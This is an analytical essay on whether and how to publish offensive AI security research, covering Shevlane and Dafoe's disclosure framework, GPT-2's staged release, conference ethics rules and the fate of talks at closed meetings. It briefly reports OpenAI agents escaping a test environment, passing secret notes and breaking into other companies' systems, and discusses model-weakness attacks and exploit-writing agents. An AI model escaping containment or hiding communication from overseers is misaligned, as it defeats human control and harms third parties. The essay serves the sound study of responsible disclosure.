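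Published attack research helps attackers only if they can absorb and apply it. That depends on whether they read this kind of research, whether they understand it, and how much of a complete attack it contains. Some publications include everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and much more expertise. Even purely defensive work can help attackers, since an explanation of how a detector works may also reveal how to avoid it.

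The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They are skilled enough to use the research but not skilled enough to have done it themselves. If *a* is the chance that an attacker can apply the published knowledge, and *d* is the chance that she would have obtained it anyway, publication improves her chances of attacking by roughly

a × (1 − d)

Publication helps some attackers more than others, as three invented examples show. A novice has a 5% chance of applying a paper's result and no chance of discovering it alone, so publication adds five percentage points to the novice's chance of using it. A criminal gang has an 80% chance of applying the result and a 20% chance of getting it anyway, so it gains 64 points. An intelligence agency could certainly apply the result but has a 90% chance of getting it anyway, so it gains only ten points.

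Which attackers benefit from publication depends on what the researcher releases. Working code can help a novice, because running a program takes much less skill than writing one. An idea that only a handful of scientists could have had may also help an intelligence agency.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe add three more. The full list for defenders is:

- whether they already knew about the problem, or could easily have worked out the same insight
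- whether they can understand the research and apply it
- how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication
- whether an effective solution can exist, which depends on how deep the weakness lies, whether defenders can detect attacks, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence
- how cheaply the solution can spread, since a website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, while replacing locks takes action by thousands of people.

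The more harm an attack could do, the more these factors matter, whether they count for or against publication. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a paper's line of research as well as the paper itself, because later work may remove the limitations that make the current version harmless.

### Why software may be a poor guide

Under these tests, software flaws are good candidates for publication. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a given flaw without help. Publishing after the vendor has had time to write a patch therefore does little harm and can do a lot of good.

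Publishing an attack helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which are useful, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but Blaze came from computer security, where publishing such a discovery was normal. At the extreme, research on enriching uranium helps someone build a bomb but is almost no help to someone building a shelter.

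Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse was often hard to fix, like flaws in locks, because AI can imitate people. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. That attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no developer can patch. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to monitor telephone calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news, the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector was retrained on them.

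The defenders in these cases are also often large technology companies with many AI researchers. They might well discover a paper's insight themselves, so they need its publication less than a small attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this would happen more often in AI than in computer security.

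How far this applies to offensive AI research depends on the kind of research. Attacks on models fit their argument well, because developers may be unable to remove the weakness. AI-driven flaw finding fits it less well, because its targets are ordinary programs that people can patch. However, their favourable view of software assumed that patches arrive quickly. By November 2026, maintainers were known to have patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Software becomes more like the locks when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

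### The security community's case for openness

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* is about what AI researchers can learn from decades of openness in security. Security by obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a good military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. According to the paper, hiding a design can make an attack harder, but using secrecy as the main protection gives the system's owners false confidence and excludes people who might have found their mistakes.

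One of the paper's three themes is modelling. Security engineers write a threat model, which lists the attacks a system should withstand, the assumptions this depends on, and the attacks it doesn't cover. When someone publishes an attack that disproves an assumption, everyone who relied on that assumption can react. For example, the cryptographers who broke a scheme called SIDH noted in their abstract that the same attack worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. According to the paper, AI researchers have put more effort into defining what their systems guarantee than what they don't.

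Another theme is scrutiny by many people. NIST, the US standards agency, chooses new ciphers through competitions in which every design is public so that anyone can try to break it. The paper cites Schneier's point that open code makes a program safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that are found. Many AI companies' terms of service still forbid or discourage the testing that such scrutiny requires.

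The remaining theme is public trust. Most people can't judge their bank's encryption, but they benefit because experts can. The paper therefore argues that openness is worth having even when ordinary users neither understand it nor ask for it. It considers this especially true of systems they can't avoid, such as AI that an employer or a court may use to make a decision about someone who never agreed to it.

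The case study is anonymisation, which means removing personal details from a set of records so that others can use it safely. Netflix once published "anonymised" film-viewing histories, and AOL published "anonymised" search records. Some researchers doubted the technique early on, but organisations took the risk seriously because of working attacks, published from the late 1990s onwards, and became more reluctant to release such data. Researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a release reveals about individuals. Nobody has achieved perfect anonymisation, and many experts now think that nobody will.

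This is good evidence that publishing an attack can help even when no fix exists, because people can stop the dangerous practice. But publishing also does obvious harm, because nobody could recall the records that were already public, and the people in them could do little to protect themselves. The case study doesn't compare that harm with the benefit to everyone whose records stayed private as a result.

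The paper describes where its comparison with computer security fails. A security engineer can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so being fully open about the model might expose that data. If a model has memorised someone's private records, it's unclear whether a researcher should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the person concerned. Developers also train models to score well on chosen measures, and people who know the measures can game them. The paper identifies no good equivalent in security, where openness shouldn't in itself make a system less useful.

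They also admit that the parallels with security research are limited when it comes to misuse. Security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging and Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, even though criminals use both, because the same functions protect dissidents and journalists. Criminals and defenders also both use tools that find software flaws. The comparison is much less convincing for a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, since hardly anyone needs the answer for protection.

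Shevlane and Dafoe could accept most of this. Both papers favour some form of graded disclosure over releasing every detail at once. They mainly disagree about whether researchers should publish by default. In the security tradition, a researcher may postpone publication but should normally publish in the end. Shevlane and Dafoe set no such default for AI. They warn researchers not to assume that publication will help defenders, but they treat its effect on security as only one of the things to weigh. The security tradition has the longer record, but mostly with problems that somebody could repair or avoid.

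### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping the details of an attack private rests on four premises:

1. The details would give attackers a real capability.
2. Attackers would not soon have it anyway.
3. The researcher can tell defenders privately.
4. The secret will hold.

If they are all true, publication helps attackers and gives defenders little they couldn't have had privately. The researcher should then not publish, at least for a while.

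The best objection to the claim about capability is that a paper is seldom a complete attack, which is how Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws. But AI can now supply some of the missing steps, as it did when Himanshu Anand used it to build an exploit from a public notice. Details that were harmless in most readers' hands in 2020 may now help them build an attack.

The standard reply to the claim that withholding research keeps it from attackers is that others will discover it anyway. If ten other people had already reported Anand's payment flaw, his silence would have kept very little from criminals. But this reply often treats attackers as a single well-informed opponent. Shevlane and Dafoe argue for considering all attackers, because a government agency may already have a technique that thousands of fraudsters lack. They add that many more people can rebuild a system from a paper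 than could have had the original idea. Rediscovery is therefore a strong argument for publishing flaws that anyone with a commercial AI model could find, but a weak one for publishing truly new methods.

Private warnings reach only the defenders the researcher can identify. She can write to Harbour's developers, and perhaps speak at a closed venue, but she can't reach a student she has never heard of who would have thought of a better defence. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a comparison by the legal scholar Peter Swire. An army that publishes a map of its land mines learns almost nothing in return, while programmers who publish their code learn about its mistakes. The objection therefore matters most when a defence needs ideas from strangers. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues quote a junior researcher who argued similarly that if conference reviewers reject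 a paper over its ethics, its author has to find a remedy alone.

Closed groups leak, and a team that hears even a rumour that an attack is possible knows the search is worth the effort, even without the details. Brief secrecy can still be useful, since some flaws can be patched within a week.

The argument justifies a delay much better than permanent silence. Every month, someone becomes more likely to rediscover the flaw or leak it, and people who were never told about it remain exposed. The argument also justifies withholding a working exploit better than hiding the flaw itself, because few defenders need the exploit but nearly all of them would want to know that the flaw exists.

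### Three results

Now suppose the researcher has three unpublished results. The first is the Harbour flaw, which the developers have just patched. The second is an AI agent that turns software crashes into working exploits for many programs. The third is a weakness that makes models reveal secrets, and no developer knows how to remove it.

| | Patched flaw | Exploit-writing agent | Model weakness |
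|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Probably, by comparing versions | Capable teams would | Perhaps, if the wording is easy to guess |
| Could they use it? | Yes | Few from a paper, many from code | Yes, if she prints the prompts |
| Would more people work on a remedy? | Hardly any need to | Yes, for many programs | Yes, and they may be essential |
| Can a remedy exist? | Yes | One flaw at a time | Only a partial one so far |
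| Can it spread? | As hospitals install it | Slowly | Quickly to hosted models, not to old copies |

She should publish a description of the patched flaw. The hospitals need it to judge how urgently to install the patch, and attackers can learn much the same from the patch itself. She could hold back her script for a few weeks, though this will delay only attackers who can't write their own.

The exploit-writing agent is the hardest of the three cases. Defenders could use it to test their own software, or to convince a doubtful maintainer that a crash is serious. But they would have to fix every flaw it exposed, while an attacker could profit from just one. Maintainers need the part of the agent that finds a flaw and proves it, but they can usually write a patch without the part that produces a finished exploit. DARPA made its finalists release their systems, but those systems did not have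 to produce finished exploits.

She could follow that example and release the part that finds and proves flaws. She could also report the agent's success rate, its cost and the models it used, so that defenders know what to expect. She would share the exploit-writing part only with maintainers and researchers she can identify. This would probably give defenders only a few months, because another team could build something similar with the same commercial models.

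For the model weakness, she could again warn customers without revealing the prompts. But people working on defences need the prompts, and the history of anonymisation suggests that a working attack can change behaviour where a vague warning fails. She could therefore share the prompts with them and set a date, perhaps six months ahead, to reconsider keeping the prompts secret from everyone else. If attackers are already using the weakness by then, secrecy will mostly hurt defenders.

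Reasonable people may still disagree about such cases. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a flaw in an implanted wireless medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling the patients would respect their right to know and let them ask their doctors about a replacement. It would also make an attack more likely, and might frighten patients or lead them to have unnecessary surgery. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors can help estimate the danger, but not decide how much a patient's right to know should count against it.

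### Between full release and silence

Researchers can publish in many degrees. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people. The main ways of releasing less than everything are:

| Option | What she holds back | Whom it hinders most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everything, until a date | All attackers, for a while | Pointless if nobody uses the time |
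| Omitted details | The steps that make the attack work | Attackers who can't fill the gaps | Other scientists can't check the result |
| Withheld code | The working tool | Attackers with little skill | Experts can rebuild it |
| Access on request | The tool, except from approved people | Anonymous attackers | Somebody has to vet strangers |
| Staged release | The most powerful version | Attackers who can't afford to build one | A rival may release an equal |

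A researcher can combine these approaches. For the exploit-writing agent, she might publish a paper without the code, give approved maintainers the tool, and release more of it later. She can also make a publication favor defenders by spending extra time on defensive tools and releasing them first.

Leaving code out of a paper prevents less misuse than it seems to, because readers often write their own, and their versions may be easier to use than the original. Omitting the crucial steps of a method delays misuse for longer, but readers then have to take the result on trust, which is a lot to ask when the researcher works for a company that sells AI security products. Letting a few independent experts repeat the experiment in private would partly solve that problem.

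### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages instead, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" came from software security, as did many of the objections to OpenAI's approach.

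Shevlane and Dafoe followed the dispute through 2019. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI, saying that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this made openness more necessary, as in information security. The University of Washington team behind Grover argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed one to study. The team published the code, gave the larger model's weights to researchers who asked by email, and made the weights public several months later.

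Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that it was futile for OpenAI to withhold the model. Gokaslan complained that OpenAI was taking several months, when delays in disclosing software flaws often lasted only about a month. OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019.

The students showed that a small team could match GPT-2 within the year. But they started from research that OpenAI had published, so they didn't show that they would have invented GPT-2 without it. By publishing the idea and withholding the weights, OpenAI mainly hindered people who lacked the skill or money to train a model, and only until someone else released one.

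Gokaslan's comparison also leaves out the reason for delaying disclosure of a software flaw, which is to give the vendor time to write a patch. No patch could stop readers from believing fake news, so OpenAI had no obvious point at which to end its delay. Nobody can say how much fraud the delay prevented, if any. Anthropic had a clearer use for the time when it held back Mythos Preview in 2026, because selected organisations could find and fix flaws in their own software in the meantime.

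Another objection in 2019 was that people couldn't easily direct GPT-2's writing, so it would be of little use for propaganda. Within months, the Salesforce model and Grover could both take instructions such as an article's headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to consider where a line of research is heading.

### What the academic conferences require

Most academic authors face these choices when they submit a paper, and the organisers of three leading conferences give them different instructions. Two of the conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), are among the four top security conferences. The third, NeurIPS, is a machine learning conference where many researchers present attacks on models.

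| | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Recommended | Required on the submission form | Covered in a required checklist |
| When to tell the vendor | No date in the call for papers | By the rebuttal deadline | As the system's owner specifies |
| Code and data | Public unless there is good reason | Strongly encouraged | Enough information to repeat the work |
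| Who considers ethical concerns | Reviewers and programme committee | Research ethics committee, which advises the chairs | Ethics reviewers, who advise the programme committee |

All three can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the clearest rule on software flaws. It strongly recommends that authors tell vendors before submitting a paper, and requires them to do so by the rebuttal deadline, when they answer the reviewers' criticisms. The chairs allow a longer wait only in exceptional cases, and reviewers may reject a paper whose authors told no one about the flaw. Authors who present a new kind of attack must also discuss how others could misuse it. The organisers publish accepted papers as soon as the final versions arrive, within about a month of acceptance, so a vendor told at the deadline may have little time to fix the flaw.

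USENIX has tightened and then relaxed its rules. For 2025 it made an ethics section compulsory, although it told authors that they didn't have to follow its guidelines precisely. According to Hantke and colleagues, the change surprised many authors and led to the rejection of over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. For 2026, USENIX required authors to attest that they had read the guidelines, considered the ethics of the work and written an appendix of up to a page. The appendix had to analyse how the research affected everyone with a stake in it, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For Harbour, those people would include patients, who may not know that the program exists.

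For 2027, USENIX only encourages an ethics appendix, but reviewers must assess the research and its implications. It still requires an open science appendix, in which authors say how others can get their code and data or explain why others can't. Authors may withhold material from the public because of "adversarial risk", but should show it to reviewers if they can. For 2026, USENIX named zero-day exploits as a possible exception to its sharing rule. These rules make release the default and require researchers who withhold code to explain why, in keeping with the security tradition.

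Authors can also ask USENIX to embargo a paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. A paper whose final version was due on 14 January could then stay private for almost seven more months, more than twice the 90 days that Project Zero currently gives a vendor. The embargo helps only if the author has told the vendor about the flaw.

Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS expects authors who expose a flaw to follow the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works when the owner has a reasonable policy, but it works badly for models, because companies often exclude model weaknesses from their policies or set no date after which a researcher may publish. Elm, the invented company that sent only an automatic reply, could hold up a paper indefinitely by doing nothing. NeurIPS also asks authors to release risky models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users,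 and to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. It may be hard to do both in an attack paper.

The code also prohibits circulating research that "facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, this could cover almost any working exploit, but the disclosure rule implies that NeurIPS accepts papers about flaws. NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right in its handbook to investigate authors even after publication. It can revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' employers.

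### How reviewers apply the rules

Reviewers reject few papers over ethics alone. NeurIPS (2026) describes a second review, in which ethics specialists suggest ways to reduce the harm from papers that worry the main reviewers. The programme committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

Hantke and colleagues studied the four top security conferences through 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers, some of whom had chaired the committees. At conferences with an ethics committee, one or two of its members examine a flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation. The programme chairs then decide. Interviewees mostly saw rejection as a necessary last resort. Authors who failed to tell a vendor about a flaw can often still do so during the rebuttal period, but nobody can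 undo harm to people who took part in an experiment.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's maintainers, without their consent, by deliberately sending them flawed code changes. IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper for its 2021 conference, and the outcry helped persuade conferences to set up ethics committees.

The system still has gaps. Committee members usually see only papers that a reviewer has flagged, and a reviewer absorbed in technical details may not notice an ethical problem. They also see the research only after it is finished. One interviewee knew of a paper that one top conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines changed from year to year, and two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or using language models to write their ethics sections. The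 sample is small and probably favours people who care about ethics, so careless ethics statements may well be more common than the interviews suggest.

Reviewers also have limited power over what becomes public. Both USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors give talks and post their papers online during review. The researcher could show the model's weakness at a closed venue, post the full method the next day and submit the paper to either conference. If the ethics committee then objected, it could keep the paper out of the proceedings, but the method would already be online.

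## What becomes public after a closed meeting

A researcher who presents a result at a closed meeting may post all of it online the next day, wait a year, or never publish it. Nobody keeps a register of what happens to such talks, but organisers, speakers and guests have left enough evidence to follow work from five meetings.

Speakers release some of the work presented at a closed meeting in full at about the time it takes place, with what an outsider needs to use or check the work. Other work comes out later, or only as a summary that participants write afterwards. Some never comes out, apart perhaps from a title.

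| Meeting | Who could attend | What came out | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive AI Con, October 2025 | Invited guests | Code for one tool, Cyber-AutoAgent | None |
| LABScon, September 2025 | Invited guests and successful speakers | Videos of 11 talks | 19 days to almost 9 months |
| Dagstuhl Seminar 25461, November 2025 | Invited guests and a few applicants | A summary | 8 months |
| Oxford workshop, February 2017 | Experts the organisers brought together | A report | 12 months |
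| AI Security Forum, August 2025 | Applicants the organisers approved | The programme, and recordings if speakers agreed | Up to each speaker |

### Released in full

Cyber-AutoAgent, which tests web applications for weaknesses, is the simplest case. Only invited guests could hear the talk in Oceanside, but the code was already on GitHub, a public software-sharing site, when Aitel wrote about the talk on the conference's last day and told his readers to install the tool. The guests therefore had no head start with it. They did hear the speakers explain a design that Aitel found innovative, and could question them, but the organisers recorded neither the explanation nor the questions.

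Some research from LABScon 2025 became public almost as fast. LABScon is an invite-only conference on hackers and malware run by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Journalists attend, and SentinelOne (2025) encouraged researchers to submit original findings to secure a place.

Two SentinelLABS researchers, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, spoke there about malware that uses a language model to write its code while it runs. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* explains that this malware contains access keys and prompts that defenders can search for. The team searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 containing such keys. Searching for prompts led them to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware of this kind.

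The conference ended on 20 September. Two days later, Paganini (2025) reported the discovery publicly in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The research team also wrote a blog post, and a video of the talk followed in November. Other security firms could then copy the search method, but malware authors also learned what to hide.

### Released later

LABScon talks that become public often appear months after the conference. SentinelLABS's *LABScon* lists the recordings that the organisers release as "Replay" videos. SentinelLABS posted the first from 2025 on 9 October, 19 days after the conference, and the eleventh on 11 June 2026. Half of them took about six months or more.

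The first two videos released were both about AI, and the last was a keynote by one of the organisers on why security has become so complicated. The order of release therefore has little to do with how dangerous the material is. SentinelOne may be spreading out its publicity.

The 11 videos feature 17 of the 44 speakers on LABScon's 2025 list, or 39%. Some of the other 27 may have published through their employers, and VirusTotal (2025) promised a blog post with exercises from the workshop its staff were to run. The share of speakers whose work became public is therefore at least 39%.

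### Released only as a summary

Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, holds seminars lasting up to a week and encourages participants to present unfinished work. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminars*, the seminars are by invitation only, and the centre's scientific directorate checks the organisers' guest list in advance. But anyone may apply by sending a short CV and explaining what they could contribute. The scientific director and the organisers then decide on the application together.

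Dagstuhl Seminar 25461 met from 9 to 14 November 2025 to discuss attacks on language models and risks to users' privacy. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* lists 40 participants, including Tim Van hamme, whom OpenAI had invited to its closed conference that May, and Ilia Shumailov, who later spoke at [un]prompted.

*Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, the public report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, contains abstracts of ten talks and accounts by six working groups. Dagstuhl Reports published it in July 2026, eight months after the seminar, and anyone may read and reuse it free of charge. The centre expects such a report from nearly every seminar, so the organisers couldn't easily have decided afterwards to publish nothing.

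Much of what the speakers presented was already public. Giovanni Apruzzese's talk covered two published papers, one of which tested AI-written phishing emails on 18,000 employees of three organisations. Eric Wong's abstract, on why some defences for models can't work, cites three papers that anyone can download.

The working groups produced most of the new material. One recommended that researchers look for attacks general enough to break all existing defences, and keep changing their tests so companies can't train models to pass them. It also noticed that many items in existing tests succeed or fail together, so a smaller set might be enough. The group called this an ad hoc exploration and gave no figures, so readers can't check it. The report also has no section on the panel discussion about the effects on society, or on the final day's discussion of future research.

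The Oxford workshop took place on 19 and 20 February 2017 under the Chatham House Rule. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) names 36 participants but doesn't explain how the organisers chose them. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others drafted the report from the notes and further research, sent the draft to all attendees and to outside experts, and published the report in February 2018.

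Presumably the 36 agreed to be named, despite the Rule. The report mentions some of their views without attributing them to anyone. Many doubted that anyone could prove mathematically that a complex AI system would behave as intended. Some thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in a few organisations, which the report sets aside because its subject is deliberate misuse. Readers learn that some guests would have emphasised something else, but not how many, who they were or what they argued.

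### The 2018 proposals on openness

Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers explore three alternatives to publishing everything. Researchers could assess the risks of a new capability before deciding how much to publish. They could let people use a model on a company's servers without releasing its code. Or they could share the most dangerous capabilities only with organisations that met conditions such as having good security routines or agreeing to inspections.

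All three are now familiar. OpenAI assessed the risks of GPT-2 in this way a year later and released it in stages. Companies sell access to their most powerful models without releasing the weights. Project Glasswing shared Mythos Preview selectively by giving some organisations early use of it.

The workshop may well have influenced people who later decided to keep their companies' models on company servers, but nobody has shown that they would have decided differently without it. Two of the participants, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. But companies also have a commercial reason to keep their models on their own servers, and the 2018 report noted that more of them were already doing so.

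Other questions, listed in the report's appendix, are still open: whom a researcher should tell about a flaw in an AI system, how long she should wait before publishing, and what would count as a patch. Anyone who reports a jailbreak in 2026 can get a different answer from each company.

The proposal most relevant to closed venues has received less attention. Brundage and colleagues imagined an institution that would hold back a risky paper until a defence was ready, while recording who had made the discovery first. A speaker at a closed venue currently risks losing that credit. Recording the discovery, at least, would be easy. Anthropic already publishes hashes of its unpublished findings, and a conference could do the same for each restricted paper. If a rival later claimed the discovery, the speaker could release the paper and show that it matched the hash.

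### Never released

The programme of AI Security Forum's August 2025 meeting in Las Vegas gives an unusually clear view of what speakers want to keep private. AI Security Forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* includes each speaker's privacy preferences, apparently from the organisers' planning notes. Leaving out meals, demonstrations and the opening and closing sessions, it has 23 talks, workshops and interviews:

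- For 15, the speakers asked for no restrictions.
- For five, they asked the organisers not to record the session, not to share the recording, or both.
- For the other three, there was no preference on file or the speaker was still checking with an employer.

Anthropic's Jason Clinton asked for the tightest rules: no recording, no sharing and the Chatham House Rule. His talk was about how the company reached ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models. Only the title and a one-sentence description are public.

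The restrictions on talks don't closely match the danger of the research. A talk about an AI agent that hunts for zero-days in publicly available web applications had no restrictions. Andrew Carney asked that his talk on DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge not be recorded. DARPA announced the results that same month, so the privacy probably mattered for only a short time.

If a speaker sets no restrictions, the talk can be recorded, but the recording may not be published. A refusal isn't always final. One speaker asked the organisers not to share his recording but said he might allow it later, depending on how the talk went.

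Other closed sessions make even less public. SentinelLABS's *LABScon 2025* (2025) advertised off-the-record sessions alongside the ordinary talks. Aitel's message about Offensive AI Con doesn't mention a fix for the zero-day that guests saw demonstrated. It also doesn't name the device, so owners can't tell from the message that they are affected.

### OpenAI's talk at Black Hat

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI had held a closed security conference the year before, but two of its employees, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, described this incident on 5 August at Black Hat, a large commercial security conference that sells tickets to the public.

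Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes the talk as a last-minute addition. Organisers of open conferences can therefore also move quickly if they think a subject is important enough. SHI's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident* (2026) put attendance at Black Hat at more than 23,000. A video went online the next day, and tl;dr sec (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the speakers, reported more than 500,000 views within a week.

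The speakers went beyond what was already known. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that the speakers traced the incident back to 7 May, more than two months before the attack. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) identified material in the talk that was missing from the companies' written accounts. It also noted that two news reports of the talk gave different dates for one step in the attack, one saying 26 June and the other between 4 and 6 July. Anyone can look for the answer in the video, but if the talk had not been recorded, readers would have had nothing to check the two reports against.

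OpenAI had at least three possible reasons to present publicly. One is that its advice was for defenders everywhere. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes Dalton's warning that attackers will soon deliberately use groups of cooperating agents. He urged companies to limit what each program can access, which a hundred invited guests could not have done for everyone else.

There was also less left to protect. The break-in was already public, and noze counted nine CVE numbers for Artifactory, the software the agents had misused, so at least those flaws were in the public catalogue.

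OpenAI's reputation probably mattered as well. Its agents had attacked other companies, and a private briefing would have looked like a cover-up. Speaking publicly also let it give its own account. Dalton called the incident a watershed for the whole industry, which may be true but also draws attention away from OpenAI's mistakes.

This case shows that people can discuss a serious AI attack openly and in technical detail within weeks. But OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself. A researcher with an attack method that nobody has heard of faces no such pressure and may have good reasons to start with a smaller audience.

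### Replacement, delay or improvement

People who worry about closed venues usually suspect that private talks replace publication, since a speaker who has already impressed the people she cares about may not bother to write a paper. Clinton's talk and LABScon's off-the-record sessions are the most likely examples. Showing that a talk replaced a paper would require evidence that the speaker would have published if there had been no private meeting. A speaker who refuses to be recorded might otherwise have said nothing at all, in which case the closed meeting gave the work its only audience and the public lost nothing.

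LABScon's videos are consistent with the idea that closed venues delay publication, but findings can come out before the video, as the MalTerminal research did when it became public within days, six weeks before its video. The Dagstuhl report took eight months to appear and the Oxford report took a year. These waits aren't delays in the same sense, because the meetings produced the material and there was no earlier version to hold back.

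Disclosure can also be delayed before a conference. For LABScon 2026, SentinelOne promised technical research "disclosed publicly for the first time". A researcher who makes a discovery in January and wants to present it there in September has a reason to keep it quiet for eight months. Measuring the delay from the day of the conference would miss those months. Open conferences that want new material create the same incentive.

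Supporters of closed venues would say that early criticism improves the work. The Oxford workshop, which led to a public report, provides the most detailed evidence, since participants discussed the ideas, voted on priorities and saw a draft. At another Dagstuhl seminar, on AI-powered attacks on networks, a working group's discussions also led to a public paper, *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024). But nobody can compare these publications with what the same people would have written without meeting. Ten of the Oxford report's 26 authors don't appear on the list of participants, so some of its quality may have come from people who weren't there.

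Cyber-AutoAgent and the published papers at Dagstuhl fit none of the three hypotheses because they were already public. The meeting was a chance to discuss the work or attract users.

The evidence is strongest for delay, but it mostly concerns recordings. Improvement is plausible for workshops where people set out to write something together, but less so for a conference talk with ten minutes of questions. The cases here can't show whether replacement is common or rare, because a private talk given in place of a publication leaves almost nothing to find.

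### Work that nobody can count

Anyone who studies closed venues from outside starts with the talks that became public. This makes the venues look more open than they are and can make their work look better than it is.

Suppose a closed conference has 40 talks, 20 strong and 20 weak. Speakers are more willing to release strong talks, so they release 18 of those and only six of the weak ones. Outsiders can find those 24 talks and the titles of six more, so they calculate a release rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%. The true rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

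They would also find that 18 of the 24 public talks (75%) were strong. At an open conference where half the talks are strong and every recording is published, the figure would be 50%. The two sets of talks were equally good overall, but someone comparing these figures could easily conclude that private criticism had improved the work. The speaker in Las Vegas who wanted to see how his talk went before releasing it was selecting in this way.

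Speakers also choose where to present. If those whose work describes unpatched flaws prefer closed venues, less of the work presented there will become public, even if the venue itself has no effect on anyone's decision to publish.

The number of public videos also depends on when they are counted. Three videos from LABScon 2025 were available three months after the conference, and 11 by the following June.

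### A two-year study

A better study would start with every talk a closed venue accepts, before anyone knows which will become public. The organisers would give an independent researcher a list that included restricted and withdrawn talks. For a sensitive talk, the list would need only a code number and a few facts: whether AI was the tool or the target, what kind of employer the speaker had, whether the talk involved an unpatched flaw, and whether any of the work was already public. The researcher wouldn't need to know what the flaw was, so the study wouldn't increase the number of people who could leak it.

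She would match each talk with a similar one at an open conference in the same season. She would also ask both speakers beforehand whether they planned to publish, to help separate the effect of the venue from that of the speakers' intentions.

She would then look for each piece of work after three, six, 12 and 24 months, and record whether she found nothing, a summary, a full account or working code. For flaws, she would also record when a fix came out. Reviewers who didn't know where the speaker had presented would judge the quality of the published versions against the original proposals. The three hypotheses predict different results for the closed venue compared with the open one:

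| Hypothesis | Share public after 6 months | Share public after 24 months | Improvement since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Lower | Still lower | No greater |
| Delay | Lower | About the same | No greater |
| Improvement | Could go either way | Could go either way | Greater |

More than one hypothesis could be true. A venue might delay most work, improve some of it and replace the rest.

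The main practical difficulty is the number of talks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two release rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the study needs roughly this many talks in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 80% of open talks and 60% of closed talks eventually become public, a researcher would need about 80 of each to detect the difference. If the closed figure is 70%, she would need about 290 of each. AI Security Forum had 23 sessions in Las Vegas, so even the smaller study would need several conferences to take part, or one conference over several years.

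Matching can't remove every difference between people who choose a closed venue and people who don't. Researchers could also usefully compare applicants who narrowly missed a speaking slot at the closed venue with those who narrowly got one. Both groups wanted the same audience and had work of similar quality, so if the rejected applicants published sooner or more often, the venue would be a likely cause. Offensive AI Con could supply these applicants because it runs a public call for talks.

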